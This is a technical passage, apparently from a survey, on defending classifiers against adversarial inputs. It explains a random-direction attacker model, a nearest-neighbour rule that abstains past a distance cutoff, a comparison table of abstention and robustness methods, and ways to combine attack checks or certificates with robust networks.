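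In their model, the attacker can move an input's features any distance, but only along a random line or within a random low-dimensional subspace. The attacker knows the classifier, the input and the available directions, but cannot choose those directions. If every direction were available, the attacker could give any input the features of any other, and no defence would work.

They prove that every classifier that must always answer fails against this attacker, however well separated the classes are. For any small δ, there is at least one class in which the attacker, given a single random direction, can change the label of at least a 1 − δ share of examples with probability at least 1/2 − δ each.

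The proof uses a ball in feature space so large that nearly all the examples are close to its centre. With two or more labels, some label occupies at most half of the ball, so a random point in the ball has a different label with probability at least one half. Because these examples are near the centre, the direction from one of them to a random point is practically a random direction. With ten labels, some label occupies at most a tenth of the ball, and the same argument gives a probability of about 90%.

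A learner that can abstain doesn't have to label regions of feature space far from the training data. Balcan, Blum and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the training example whose features are closest to those of the input. The rule returns that example's label if the distance is less than τ and abstains otherwise. To cause an error, the attacker must bring the input's features within τ of a training example from another class.

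Let r be the distance from the input's original features to the nearest training example of another class. With m training examples, n feature dimensions and a single random direction, the probability of an error is at most

m · (τ/r)^(n−1).

Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and τ is a tenth of r. The bound is 0.005% in ten dimensions, but in five it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. High dimensions protect the learner because a random line almost never passes close to any particular point. A similar bound holds when the attacker has several random directions, as long as there are far fewer of them than dimensions in the feature space.

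The theorem requires the classes to be well separated, so that τ can be much smaller than r. To keep false abstentions rare, most ordinary inputs must also lie within τ of a training example of their own class. Balcan, Blum and colleagues tested the rule on features from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place related images close together and unrelated ones far apart. They report that the rule achieved high robust accuracy with few abstentions and did much better than methods that cannot abstain.

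The attacker in these tests moved features in random directions, as in the abstract model. A real attacker can search for a change that gives an image the features of a chosen category. The feature-distance detector that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested failed almost completely against informed attackers. The theorem shows why abstention can be necessary, but it gives little assurance about an image classifier whose attacker can choose the direction.

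The model may fit some other problems better. For example, Balcan, Blum and colleagues describe a system that rates employers partly by their ratio of managers to other staff. A company can change this ratio as much as it likes by handing out new job titles, but may not know how the change affects the features the system uses.

### The approaches side by side

| Approach | Inputs the attacker may use | Guarantee | Main assumption | Ordinary inputs | Computation |
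|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent selective strategy | any | every answer is correct | the true rule is in the hypothesis class | may refuse many, sometimes nearly all | two fits per input, but impractical for networks |
| Rejectron | any, if the learner sees the batch first | limits on errors and false abstentions | the true rule is in the hypothesis class | few refusals if there is enough data | repeated use of an ERM |
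| Ensembles and pNML with neural networks | whatever the tests included | no guarantee that answers are correct | the networks reveal the important disagreements | depends on the cutoff | several networks, or one refit per label |
| Adversarial training | changes within a radius | none, only measured accuracy | the attacks find most harmful changes | more wrong labels | long training, one run per input |
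| Randomized smoothing | changes within a certified ℓ2 radius | the label stays the same, with high confidence | enough noisy copies | lower accuracy and some refusals | up to 100,000 runs per certificate |
| Blum and colleagues' selective classifier | changes within a radius | the answer matches the classifier's label for the original | the learner can check every possible original | refuses inputs near the boundary | a search for each input |
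| CARL and EV-AT | changes within a radius | none, only measured errors | the attacks find most accepted errors | a chosen rate of refusals | adversarial training, one run per input |
| Nearest neighbour with a cutoff | any movement in random feature directions | a low probability of error | well-separated classes in many dimensions | refuses inputs far from the training data | a search through the training examples |

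The consistent selective strategy gives the strongest guarantee when the hypothesis class is small and well understood and the attacker can submit any input. It would suit a rule with a few numerical limits, as long as someone can handle the refused cases. When an attacker can repeat one successful input many times and the system can wait for a batch, Rejectron usually refuses fewer inputs.

Adversarial training is the better choice for image recognition when the system has to answer and the likely attacks are small changes. Smoothing takes much more compute to run, but it is worth using if the user needs a proof for each image and can accept one that covers only a small radius. Neither helps much with an unfamiliar object or a heavily altered picture, which may lie far outside that radius.

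### Combining them

Adversarial pNML already combines two approaches by running an attack toward each label on an adversarially trained network. Its reported gain on CIFAR-10 was 3.7 points. A better network would have helped more, since the best one on the leaderboard scores about 15 points higher under AutoAttack than the one the method used.

An abstention rule also improves when the underlying network does. Suppose someone applied Laidlaw and Feizi's attack check to the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with both the check and the attacker limited to 8/255. If AutoAttack's results are accurate, the system would answer correctly on about 75% of unaltered images. By Laidlaw and Feizi's theorem, an attacker could cause an accepted wrong answer on at most 6.4% of images, the share that the network mislabels without an attack. With the 2019 network, the system answered correctly on 50% of unaltered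 images, and the limit was 22.9%.

This calculation assumes that the check finds every possible change of label within the radius. An attacker who knows the check would look for images on which it fails, and a search thorough enough to prevent such failures could take far longer than an ordinary prediction. The attacker could also force many refusals. To be safe from forced refusals too, an image would need the same label throughout a radius of 16/255.

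A certificate could replace the attack in this check. The system would answer only if it could prove that the label stays the same throughout the attacker's radius, so hidden gradients or a weak search could no longer cause a wrong acceptance. But it would refuse many more ordinary images, because the radii that can be proven are much smaller than the radii within which attacks fail to change the label.

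Even a perfect check of one network cannot rule out that the network misclassified the original input. A learner could reduce that risk by requiring several different networks to agree throughout the radius. For linear classifiers, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues' reliability radius requires agreement among all hypotheses consistent with the training data. With neural networks, the learner could check only a sample of the consistent hypotheses, and each additional network would require more computation and probably cause more abstentions.
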